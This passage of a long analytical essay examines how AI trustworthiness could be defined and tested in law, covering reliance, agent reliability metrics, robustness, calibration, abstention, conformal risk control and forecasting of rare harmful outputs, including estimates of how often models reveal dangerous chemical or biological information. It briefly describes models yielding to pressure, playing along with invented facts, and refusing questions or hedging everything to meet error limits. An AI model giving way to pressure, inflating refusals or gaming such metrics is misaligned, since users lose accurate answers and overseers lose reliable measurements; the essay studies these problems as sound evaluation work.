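The user who accepts everything would probably score highest on a survey of trust, although checking selectively leads to better decisions. Counting good decisions can still mislead, as the skin cancer app's accuracy does, because that user would score 99 if 99 answers were right.

Both rates depend on the users as well as the system. Specialists may catch mistakes that beginners miss, and a different screen layout may change how often either group checks. A legal definition would have to specify who takes the test and under what conditions.

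The rates also weight every mistake equally, regardless of its cost. Chu and Huang define calibrated reliance as choosing whether to rely, check or help so as to minimise the total expected cost. Suppose a check costs $5 and always catches an error that would cost $1,000. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, skipping the check costs $10 on average, so the user should check. If it is wrong 0.1% of the time, skipping costs $1 on average, so the user should rely on the system.

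Chu and Huang applied this definition to AI models that had to decide how far to rely on imperfect partners in 324 simulated scenarios, each with three decisions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice in all three decisions in 96.9% of scenarios, compared with 56.5% to 81.5% for the other six models. Needless checking was a common fault. In one scenario, six of the seven models chose a test that cost 0.30 units but reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. The experiment shows that appropriate reliance can be defined exactly, but Chu and Huang set all the costs and probabilities, which someone would have to estimate in a hospital.

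### Scoring the system itself

Some researchers score the system instead of the person relying on it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks such as web research and customer service. They used twelve metrics to cover four dimensions:

- consistency, or how much results, actions and costs vary when the agent repeats a task
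- robustness, or how much accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or the tester rewords the request
- predictability, or how well the agent's stated confidence matches its success
- safety, or how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are

For one of their consistency metrics, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and calculated (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds every time or fails every time scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. They designed the metric this way to measure reliability separately from ability, so a law that used it would also need an accuracy requirement.

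Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, despite large gains in accuracy. Most agents coped well with technical faults, but many did worse when the tester merely rephrased the instructions. An average success rate would not reveal this pattern. Faulty answer keys can also distort the scores by making an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks in the customer-service test, and predictability improved for almost all agents when Rabanser and colleagues left these tasks out.

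*A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova et al., 2026) presents a method for cases where no verified answer is available. It estimates how closely a small model's output resembles what a larger "expert" model would write. The expert answers a set of questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the small model's, token by token. They then build a tool that uses the small model's internal signals to estimate whether each token would match the expert's. They combine these estimates with standard measures of the model's confidence into 15 indicators, and train a classifier to judge whether a whole answer is correct.

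Once trained, the method needs neither the expert nor a verified answer, but the classifier has to learn from answers that a person or another program has labelled right or wrong. The comparison with the expert is also crude, because a token counts as correct only if the expert used the same one in the same position. A right answer in different words can therefore score badly, and a mistake that the expert shares can score well. In tests, the new estimates helped most with short programs and medical questions, and results in mathematics were mixed.

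Despite the paper's title, the method estimates whether an answer is likely to be correct, not how much anyone trusts it. A company could use it to choose which answers a person should check. But it would be a poor legal definition of trustworthiness, because the result depends on which expert model the company picks.

### What a single score hides

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score. They treat safety as a separate constraint because, if it were included in the average, an agent that behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still score well.

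Their safety score has a similar weakness. It is 1 minus the expected harm per task, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent with a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent with a low-severity violation in 4%.

Whoever chooses the weights also influences the result. Ferrario describes a vendor that offers airports two face-recognition systems with the same accuracy. One is faster and scores higher on an index of "system operational adequacy", so the vendor charges much more for it. But passengers are queuing anyway, so the extra speed makes no difference to them.

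A law could set a minimum for each dimension, so that strength in one couldn't make up for failure in another. But each added test gives a compliant system another chance to fail by bad luck. If a system meets all twelve minimums, and each test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing it, the system has a 46% chance of failing at least one. The regulator would have to allow for this when choosing the pass marks.

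### A theorem about robust behaviour

Even a definition of a single dimension can be too strict for any useful system to meet. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves this for a common definition of robustness. Under that definition, a system classifies an image robustly if it gives the same label to every realistic image within a fixed distance of it, measured by differences between pixels. Hornischer assumes that a label is trustworthy only if the system robustly classifies every image to which it gives that label.

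The proof for this simple case uses a chain of similar images:

1. Take a handwritten 2 that the system labels "2" and a handwritten 7 that it doesn't.
2. Change the 2 into the 7 gradually, in steps smaller than the fixed distance.
3. If the label "2" is trustworthy, it is robust for the starting image, so the next image must also get the label "2".
4. The same reasoning applies to each image in turn, so the system must also label the 7 as "2", which contradicts the starting point.

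Only a label that the system gives to every image, or to none, can therefore be trustworthy. This version assumes that a chain of realistic images connects any two images. Hornischer's main theorem doesn't need that assumption or any particular measure of distance. It relies on four principles:

- **Factivity:** if a system shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour.
- **Robustness:** every trustworthy behaviour is robust.
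- **Countermodels:** if a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some input, there is an input on which it is robustly absent.
- **Moore-closure:** if a behaviour is trustworthy, it is also trustworthy that small changes can't trick the system into it.

Together, the principles rule out borderline cases, although each sounds reasonable on its own. For any given input, a system must show a trustworthy behaviour either on all similar inputs or on none.

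One option is to let the required distance shrink as an input approaches the boundary between two labels. This gives up Countermodels, but Hornischer considers the result too weak, because a typical neural network that recognises stop signs would count as robust however badly its developer had trained it.

He finds a probabilistic definition more promising. Under this definition, a behaviour is robust if it occurs on more than a set share of similar inputs, with closer inputs counting for more. This breaks strict Factivity, because a behaviour can be common among similar inputs but absent on the input itself. The theorem doesn't apply to this definition because the definition also gives up Countermodels. Breaking strict Factivity alone wouldn't be enough, since the theorem also holds with a weaker form of Factivity.

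Hornischer's example has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and a threshold of two-thirds. The system shows the behaviour on *a* but not on *b*. When the tester starts from *a*, the weights are 75% for *a* and 25% for *b*, so the behaviour is robust there. From *b*, the weights are 50% each, so neither the behaviour nor its absence reaches two-thirds. The behaviour meets the robustness requirement without occurring on every input, but its absence is not robust on either input.

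A legal rule against any change of output within a fixed distance of an input would therefore be impossible to meet wherever categories shade into each other, as benign and malignant moles may do. Such a rule could work if the operating domain left a clear gap between categories. Elsewhere, the law should permit a stated share of failures among similar inputs, as RoMA's estimates for single images would allow. It should also specify how testers choose those inputs and what the system must do in borderline cases, such as refer them to a person. The theorem supports allowing some failures but doesn't determine how many.

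The law would also have to state whether the share applies to each requirement separately or to all of them together. A system that meets each of ten requirements on 95% of similar inputs could meet all ten on only 50% of those inputs, if it never fails two requirements on the same input.

### Checking a definition against harm in use

The best evidence that a definition works would be that scores before release predict harm afterwards. For example, a regulator could score several customer-service agents, then record how often each one issues a wrong refund or exposes private data under comparable conditions. The score should predict these failures better than accuracy alone does, and independent laboratories should get similar results for the same agent. If agents with equal scores caused very different amounts of harm, the definition would be missing something important.

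Rabanser and colleagues' scores come from two sets of test tasks, and Ermilova and colleagues tested medical answers with multiple-choice questions. Neither set of results shows how much harm the systems would cause in use. Driving may provide better evidence, because the Automated Vehicles Act requires the British government to assess every year how driverless vehicles perform, including how far their performance matches the safety principles. The government could check whether the vehicles that did best in the authorisation tests later injured fewer people. Data on injuries and damage will accumulate sooner than data on deaths, but Koopman and Widen caution that it isn't yet clear how well less severe crashes predict fatal ones.

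## Whether epistemic robustness can be measured

A chatbot may answer a question correctly when a user asks it plainly, but get it wrong when the user leaves out context, rewords the question, builds it on a false premise or keeps disputing the answer. Accuracy on plain questions doesn't measure this aspect of epistemic robustness, so some researchers have designed tests that deliberately introduce these difficulties.

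### The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test

Baxi (2025), in *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)*, tries to measure how well a model's knowledge holds up when it has less text to work from and then meets an invented fact. The tester gives the model a reference text on a textbook concept, such as natural selection or Newton's second law. Depending on the run, the model receives the whole text, only the first 75%, 50% or 25% of its characters, or nothing. A second model, GPT-5.1, then interviews it in five turns:

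1. It asks for the central idea.
2. It asks for a real-world example.
3. It asks for a detail that someone could verify, such as a date or a name.
4. It sets a trap by mentioning something fictional, such as the thesis of a professor who doesn't exist, and asks for an evaluation.
5. It asks a follow-up question to find out whether the model adds further inventions.

Baxi ran the test on nine models, with eight concepts and five text lengths, which produced 1,800 answers. Three AI judges scored each answer from 0 to 1 for factual accuracy and for coherence. Baxi then combined the scores into an index:

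Index = (*H* × *R*) ÷ (*A* + 1 − *S*)

*H* is the largest share of the text that the tester can remove while accuracy stays at 0.70 or above, and *R* is the average coherence across all text lengths. *A* is the average accuracy of incoherent answers, and *S* is the average coherence of answers that are at least slightly accurate.

OpenAI's o4-mini came first with 0.914, GPT-5 scored 0.534, and Claude Haiku 4.5 came last with 0.468. Baxi concludes that a model's ability to reject fabrications predicts its robustness, and that its size doesn't. The evidence on size is weak because, with only nine models, the correlation of 0.083 has a confidence interval from −0.58 to 0.68, so a fairly strong link in either direction remains possible.

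The conclusion about fabrications contradicts the data. Accuracy in the trap turn had a correlation of −0.817 with the index, so the models that handled the trap more accurately tended to score lower. One reason may be that the formula's divisor includes *A*, the accuracy of a model's incoherent answers, so higher accuracy lowers the score. GPT-5's score is 0.690 ÷ (0.982 + 0.310), or 0.534. If *A* had been 0.5 instead of 0.982, it would have scored 0.85. A regulator who relied on the index would prefer o4-mini to Claude Haiku, even though fluent but inaccurate answers, which are the most likely to deceive a user, made up 14% of o4-mini's results and only 1.5% of Claude Haiku's.

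Baxi defines a model as "brittle" if it scores 0.30 or below, but the results apply that label to four models that scored between 0.468 and 0.545. No person checked the AI judges' scores. Baxi acknowledges that a model that discusses a fictional professor's thesis may be playing along with the interviewer instead of believing the claim. The concepts were so familiar that four of the nine models, including Claude Haiku, stayed above the accuracy threshold with no text at all, so shortening the text hardly tested these models.

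The interview is still useful without the index. A tester could report the error rate for each turn and text length, which would give a risk curve plotted against the amount of missing text.

### Rival definitions

Researchers have not agreed on what epistemic robustness means, and several use the similar term "epistemic stability" for different things. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tests whether AI systems that grade outputs keep their verdicts when someone alters the input or pushes back. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) counts the turns before a model gives up a basic truth or suspends judgement on it. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) calls an engineering procedure stable if it yields consistent, repeatable and defensible results. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calculates the share of a model's judgements that do not logically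 conflict with an earlier set.

A model could do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, its judgements could be perfectly consistent but false. Even two tests of pressure can give different results. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), Nemotron 3 Super gave way to the first challenge in 23.6% of cases, less often than three other models. But after a further counter-argument its position worsened in 31.6% of cases, while Llama 3.3 recovered in 47.0%, a difference that a test with one round of pressure would have missed.

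Resistance is also the wrong aim when the user is right. In an experiment with 800 questions, *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) challenged models' wrong answers with valid clinical evidence and their correct answers with insistence alone. Models that stood firm under pressure tended to be harder to correct. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026), which covers advice that has no verifiable right answer, likewise rejects the idea that an unchanging answer is always better. A legal target would therefore have to reward a model for changing its answer in response to evidence, but not for changing it for any other reason.

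Calibration, faithful expression of uncertainty and the risk-coverage curve have more exact definitions, though each covers only part of the idea.

### Calibration

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into bands by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

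ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub> ÷ *n*) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

Here *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in band *b*, and *n* is the total. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. It is 95% confident in 600 answers, of which 570 are right, so that band has no gap. It is 90% confident in the other 400, of which 330 (82.5%) are right, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The ECE is 0.4 × 7.5, or 3 percentage points.

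Another system with the same answers could get a perfect score by claiming 90% confidence in each, since exactly 90% are right. But that figure wouldn't help users find the 100 mistakes. The first system scores worse even though its confidence is more informative.

*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly expected calibration error (ECE) can distort a comparison between confidence estimators. Suppose a model is right half the time. An estimator that assigns 75% confidence to every right answer and 25% to every wrong one separates the two perfectly, but its ECE is 25 points. An estimator that assigns 50% to every answer has an ECE of zero. ECE also ignores the stakes. With the first estimator, a user who needs 90% confidence before letting an AI trade shares would never let it trade, while a user who needs only 50% for a literature summary could rely on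 the estimator completely.

Their alternative, EURO, scores the decisions that a confidence estimate leads to as a share of what a perfect estimate would achieve. It gives more weight to rejecting wrong answers when mistakes are serious. A perfect estimator scores 1 on average across all levels of risk, but an uninformative one still scores 0.75. An uninformative estimator would therefore pass a regulatory minimum of 0.7, so the minimum has to be set well above what such an estimator achieves.

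### Faithful expression of uncertainty

Most users never see a confidence score. They read sentences, so another approach is to test whether the wording matches the model's own confidence. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) introduced this formula for an answer that contains *N* assertions:

Faithfulness = 1 − (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

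Decisiveness is how certain an assertion sounds, from 0 to 1. *MetaFaith* (2025) uses the example "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which contains two assertions. Suppose the model's confidence is 1 in the first and 0.9 in the second, and their decisiveness is 1 and 0.5, the second being lower because of "possibly". The gaps between confidence and decisiveness are 0 and 0.4, so the faithfulness score, which is 1 minus the average gap, is 0.8. Here the model hedges too much, but hedging too little would also lower the score.

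To estimate a model's confidence, a tester asks it the same question many times and counts how many of the new answers don't contradict the original. To rate decisiveness, researchers usually use another AI model. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), such a model's ratings of short answers correlated with human ratings at 0.884. This correlation is high enough for comparing systems, but a regulator would want people to check the cases near a legal limit.

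Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that faithfulness is more achievable than eliminating errors, because a model can't always detect that it is wrong but does contain the information about whether its answers vary. They also propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations, so that a wrong answer with a suitable warning becomes "a useful hypothesis".

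This definition would help users only if the warnings were selective. A company could add "I may be mistaken" to every sentence and report no confident errors. The faithfulness formula partly prevents this because it penalises unnecessary hedging. But it doesn't compare answers with the facts, so a model that confidently repeats the same falsehood every time gets a perfect score. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge can remove them. They also warn that a model might learn to imitate doubt, for instance by hedging whenever a question contains a rare name.

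Another difficulty is that a model can use the same uncertainty phrase at different levels of confidence in different kinds of task. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of tasks. They worked out each model's average confidence when it used a phrase such as "I think", then used those averages to predict its confidence in new sentences. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on the same kind of task and 0.26 on different kinds. A user who learned what "probably" meant in a model's history answers therefore couldn't assume that it meant the same in its medical ones. The average confidence levels for different phrases also fell within a narrow range, which made the phrases hard to tell apart.

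### The risk-coverage curve

If a system attaches a confidence score to each answer and withholds answers that score below a threshold, a tester can vary the threshold to trace a risk-coverage curve. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions answered. If the scores are informative, it also lowers the error rate among the answers given.

The table extends the invented case of 1,000 questions with 100 wrong answers.

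| What the system does | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| Declines 300 questions at random | 700 | 70 | 70% | 10% |
| Declines 300 questions that contain 80 of the errors | 700 | 20 | 70% | 2.9% |
| Answers only its 50 safest questions | 50 | 1 | 5% | 2% |

Declining questions at random lowers coverage without reducing the error rate. Declining questions the system is more likely to get wrong cuts the error rate on the remaining questions from 10% to 2.9%, but the system would have answered 220 of the 300 declined questions correctly.

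If a law capped the error rate at 3% and ignored coverage, the last two systems would both pass, and the one that answers only 50 questions would look better. A minimum coverage of 70% would exclude it. A coverage minimum alone would not work either, because the system that declines at random also meets it. A legal target therefore has to fix both numbers on the same set of questions. Otherwise a company could meet the error limit by refusing questions, or the coverage minimum by adding easy ones.

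Common scores obscure the trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first answers 0.05% of all questions wrongly, against 8% for the second, but it answers only 4.95% correctly, against 72%. These figures don't show which model is better at recognising its own mistakes, because the second might also be 99% accurate on the 5% of questions it is most confident about. The paper recommends comparing error rates at the same coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered.

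Zhang and colleagues also compare two ways of making a model decline to answer. A developer can train the model itself to abstain, which largely fixes its coverage, or can filter its answers afterwards with an adjustable threshold. With a strong confidence estimate, the filter picked out errors about as well as training did. Across nine combinations of model and test, 84.6% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong, compared with 84.3% for a leading training method. An adjustable threshold suits regulation better, since the same model could meet a strict error limit in a hospital and a looser one in a quiz game.

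How far a system can reduce its errors by withholding answers depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which calibration doesn't guarantee. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate. To bring errors down to 5% of the answers it gave, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers, which implies that it would answer only about 38% of all questions. It had a 71% chance of giving a random right answer more confidence than a random wrong one. Published methods mostly reach 70% to 85% on this measure for realistic factual questions, and even at 85% the model would lose about 28% of its right answers. A regulator who set limits on both errors and withheld answers without checking this trade-off could easily demand a combination that no current system can reach.

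### Conformal risk control

A developer still has to choose the threshold. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, is a way to do so with a mathematical guarantee. The developer collects *n* cases with known answers, called the calibration set, and decides how to score the loss in each. The developer then picks the least cautious setting, λ, that satisfies this condition:

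(*n* × average loss at λ + *B*) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ α

*B* is the largest possible loss in one case and α is the permitted average loss. Adding *B* means assuming that the next case will be as bad as possible. In the invented example, the loss could be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer or a declined question. With 1,000 calibration questions and a limit of 3%, the developer could choose any threshold that leaves at most 29 wrong answers, because (29 + 1) ÷ 1,001 is just under 3%.

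The method then guarantees that the expected loss on the next case is no more than α for any model and any distribution of scores, so it doesn't need the bell curve that RoMA assumes. But the guarantee is an average over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. When Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to limit the missed part of tumours in medical images to 10%, the missed part averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. Levy and Perl's certificate is stricter in this respect, since it requires an upper bound that holds with a stated confidence.

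The original method also requires that more caution never increases the loss. That is true of wrong answers per question asked, but not of the error rate among answered questions. If the system with 20 errors in 700 answers declined another 100 questions, all of which it would have got right, its error rate would rise from 2.9% to 3.3%. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the guarantee to this case by adding a margin:

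Error rate ≤ α + 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × *K* ÷ (*n* + 1)

*K* is the expected maximum number of ranked cases by which the threshold moves when the developer leaves out any one case. With 1,000 cases, a 3% limit and a *K* of 5, the guaranteed limit is about 4%. A more erratic confidence score would make *K* larger and the guarantee weaker.

Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, guarantee both a minimum coverage and a maximum loss, which is close to what a legal target needs. However, their system can give a list of possible labels instead of a single answer, and a longer list is more likely to contain the right one. A law that used this method would also have to limit the length of the list, because otherwise a diagnostic tool could comply by listing every disease in its label set.

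All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration set. The cases must be exchangeable, meaning that a new case could equally well have come at any position in the sequence. Changes in who uses a system or what they ask can break this assumption. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested shifts in the mix of question groups and found that the standard method exceeded a 10% error limit in up to 47% of trials.

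An average can also hide a high error rate in one group, so Salem and colleagues set separate thresholds by subject and difficulty. For two models on a science test, this eliminated violations in all 500 trials, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder test, the method either made models decline every question or left some excess errors. The approach also needs calibration data from every group, and it can't protect a group that nobody has defined.

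### The accuracy paradox

Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Paradox in Large Language Models*, object to making accuracy the main regulatory target. They argue that pursuing it can make some harms worse, for three reasons. Developers may improve how fluent and authoritative an answer sounds instead of how well the evidence supports it. Users check a system less as it becomes more accurate, so the remaining mistakes do more damage. Accuracy scores also miss answers that contain no false statement but still mislead, such as a summary that presents a disputed view as a consensus, flattery that reinforces a bad decision, or advertising inside apparently neutral advice.

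The argument about fluency is the weakest. Much of it concerns training on human ratings, which can reward a confident tone. A test that checks facts against a reliable answer key gives no credit for tone, unless the graders mistake fluency for accuracy. Over-trust is a more serious worry, but a regulator can measure it by testing how often users accept wrong answers, and a lower error rate may still reduce total harm.

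The risk-coverage curve does not address the problem of misleading truths. A medical answer can describe one treatment correctly and leave out a better one, and the tester would count it as right. The best reply is that an error limit should apply only to questions with checkable answers, alongside separate tests for other faults. For example, a tester could compare the advice a model gives with and without a commercial sponsor, or change the opinion the user expresses and see whether the answer changes. Li and colleagues want other safeguards to complement better accuracy.

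### When a calibrated model still misleads

DeVilling (2025) makes a different objection in *The Polite Liar*: calibration measures a model's hidden confidence scores instead of what it tells people. Suppose a model answers 50 trivia questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if every reply reads "The answer is X", users have no warning that 30% of the answers are wrong.

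This objection rules out using calibration alone, but the faithfulness formula can detect the fault. If repeated sampling also puts the model's confidence at 0.7, and each reply has a decisiveness of 1, the score is 0.7 instead of 1. A law could also require the interface to display the confidence figure, which would avoid the unstable vocabulary that Liu and Cohan found.

DeVilling also proposes comparing how confident an answer sounds with how well evidence supports it. The ratio would be near 1 when the two match and well above 1 when the model overstates its case. This would catch the confident, consistent falsehoods that faithfulness misses. But nobody has a reliable way to measure that support. DeVilling admits that overlap with retrieved documents depends on the quality of the documents, and that counting citations may reward long answers.

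Some developers may reply that users prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues suggest marking only the doubtful part of an answer, such as one date or one line of code, so that the rest stays direct.

### What a testable claim would have to state

A company's claim that its chatbot is "epistemically robust" can't be tested as it stands. For a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, a regulator would have to state at least the following, here with invented values:

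1. The questions and the answer key, such as 2,000 questions drawn at random from those users asked in the past three months, with answers that two pharmacists agree on.
2. The pressure, including how many times the tester rewords each question, how much context is missing, which false premises appear and how many rounds of unsupported objection follow.
3. The corrections that the chatbot must accept, such as valid clinical evidence against a wrong answer.
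4. What counts as an error, including whether "probably" excuses a wrong answer and whether a vague reply counts as answering or declining.
5. The minimum coverage and maximum error rate at each level of pressure, such as 70% and 3% for plain questions, and 60% and 5% after three objections.
6. How the chatbot must express uncertainty, such as a displayed percentage or a fixed meaning for each phrase, and how closely this must match its actual accuracy.
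7. The groups and topics to which the limits apply separately, so that good results on common medicines can't hide errors on rare ones.
8. Who grades the answers, and how many of an AI judge's decisions people must check.
9. The required confidence in the result, and the changes in the model or its users that trigger a new test.

The developer would also have to set the threshold for declining before the test, using different questions, because a threshold chosen to suit the test questions would make the error rate look too low. If the chatbot then answered 1,400 of the 2,000 plain questions, at most 31 of its answers (about 2.2%) could be wrong for the test to show with 95% confidence that its true error rate was below 3%.

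## Whether very small risks can be measured before release

About 1,400 graded answers can show that a chatbot's error rate is below 3%. Levy and Perl borrow a limit from aviation of one failure in a billion, which is 30 million times lower than 3%. Arithmetic alone is enough to show that some ways of checking such a low limit cannot work.

### The number of tests without a failure

Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it will meet, and a tester draws *n* of those inputs at random. Each test has a chance of 1 − *p* of going well, so the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, the tester needs enough tests that a system failing at rate *p* would get through them all at most 5% of the time. For any confidence level *C*, the condition is:

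(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms gives the number of tests:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −ln(1 − *C*) ÷ *p*

The approximation works when *p* is small. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so showing that the probability of failure is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 tests with no failures. At 99%, −ln(0.01) is about 4.6, so showing that it is below one in a billion takes about 4.6 billion.

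These are minimums, because a single failure raises the number of tests needed to make the same claim from 3,000 to about 4,740. A system can also meet the one-in-a-thousand limit and still fail the test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. A developer who wants to pass reliably must build a system with a failure rate far below the limit or plan a longer test that allows some failures.

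Levy and Perl propose a different calculation, based on Hoeffding's inequality. It adds a margin of error, *t*, to the observed failure rate, and the number of tests depends on the square of that margin:

*n* ≥ −ln(1 − *C*) ÷ (2*t*<sup>2</sup>)

Even if the tester sees no failures, the margin of error *t* can't be larger than the limit. For a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the formula gives about 2.3 billion billion tests.

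| Limit on the failure rate | Failure-free tests, 95% confidence | Failure-free tests, 99% confidence | Tests under Hoeffding's inequality, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 2.3 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 billion billion |

Hoeffding's inequality requires so many tests because it doesn't take into account that failures are rare. It has to hold even for a system that fails half the time, whose test results vary much more. Levy and Perl say developers benefit from being able to calculate the number of tests in advance, but they don't calculate it for their own example. They acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

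gRoMA, their tool for whole categories of input, needs fewer images if the scores of individual images can vary only within a narrow range. But to certify one in a billion with a million images, someone would have to know beforehand that the failure rates of different images never differ by more than about seven in ten million. That is nearly as hard to establish as the limit itself.

### Failures per hour and failures per image

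The camera in the braking example records 30 images a second, so one failure in a billion hours means about one misread image in 100 trillion. A tester would need about 500 trillion failure-free images to show this with 99% confidence. One camera would take 525,000 years to record that many.

No developer will run that test, so Levy and Perl rely on the tail of RoMA's fitted bell curve. RoMA's estimates for six small networks were within one percentage point of the exact values, but that margin is about a trillion times as large as a limit of one in 100 trillion.

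Extrapolating from a fitted tail assumes that the curve keeps its shape where the tester has no data. Even if it does, small errors in the fit can produce large errors in the estimated risk. With 1,000 scores, an estimate of the standard deviation can be 4% too low. If it is, a failure estimated at one in a billion would have a true chance of about four in a billion.

Extrapolation also assumes that rare failures have the same cause as the near misses the tester uses to estimate their rate. Levy and Perl warn that random sampling can miss a small region of inputs where a network fails badly, so that an unsafe system gets a certificate. If one disturbed image in a million falls in such a region, a random sample of 1,000 images will miss it 99.9% of the time. The true failure rate would be at least 1,000 times the one-in-a-billion limit, but the bell curve would not show this.

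Combining independent systems, as aviation engineers do, takes far less testing. Two braking systems that each fail once in 31,600 uses would fail together once in a billion, provided their failures were independent. A tester could check each system with about 146,000 failure-free tests. But two networks trained on similar images may fail on the same ones. If the second network also failed in one in a hundred of the first network's failures, they would fail together about once in 3 million uses, over 300 times the limit. Testing directly how often both fail would again take 4.6 billion tests.

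### How risk grows with use

Very small rates of harmful answers matter because people use AI systems so often. If each query has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 1% over 10,000 queries and 63% over a million. A trial of 10,000 queries would therefore probably produce no harmful answers, even though the same system would produce about 1,000 over a billion queries.

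The average also hides differences between queries. Suppose, with invented figures, that one query in 10,000 produces a harmful answer 1% of the time and the others never do. The overall rate is still one in a million. But a user who found that query and repeated it 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Two recent methods use such differences to estimate how often rare failures occur from far fewer tests.

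### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures at a scale up to 1,000 times larger than that of their tests. They estimated the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer, whereas a normal test records only whether an answer was harmful. This probability can be informative even if every answer the tester sees is safe.

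The researchers then looked at how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows. A result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for floods and other rare extremes, implies that the rise often follows a regular pattern. If *p* is the probability for the riskiest query, −ln(*p*) shrinks by about the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. Then −ln(*p*), where *p* is the chance for the riskiest query, has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 6.1 for 10,000 queries and 4.1 for 100,000, which correspond to chances of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten riskiest queries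 in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

The main experiment in "Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" used requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. It tested two Claude models and the untuned versions of both, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer to any single query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. Larger tests gave better forecasts, with 86% falling within a factor of ten when 900 queries were used to forecast the result for 90,000.

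For comparison, Jones and colleagues also fitted a bell curve to the transformed probabilities of all the queries. It underestimated the highest probability in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten riskiest queries. When they forecast how many queries would exceed a set level of risk, the bell curve was wrong by a factor of 2,000 with 100 test queries and by a factor of 11,000 with 1,000 test queries, so more data didn't help. The method based on the ten riskiest queries was wrong by a factor of six or seven. These results show that a curve that describes typical cases can be badly wrong about extreme ones, although RoMA fits its bell curve to different scores and may not fail in the same way.

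Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses answers that give the same information in other words. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and searched them for a key term. Its forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and they were right in 75% of cases about whether any query would produce the information more than half the time.

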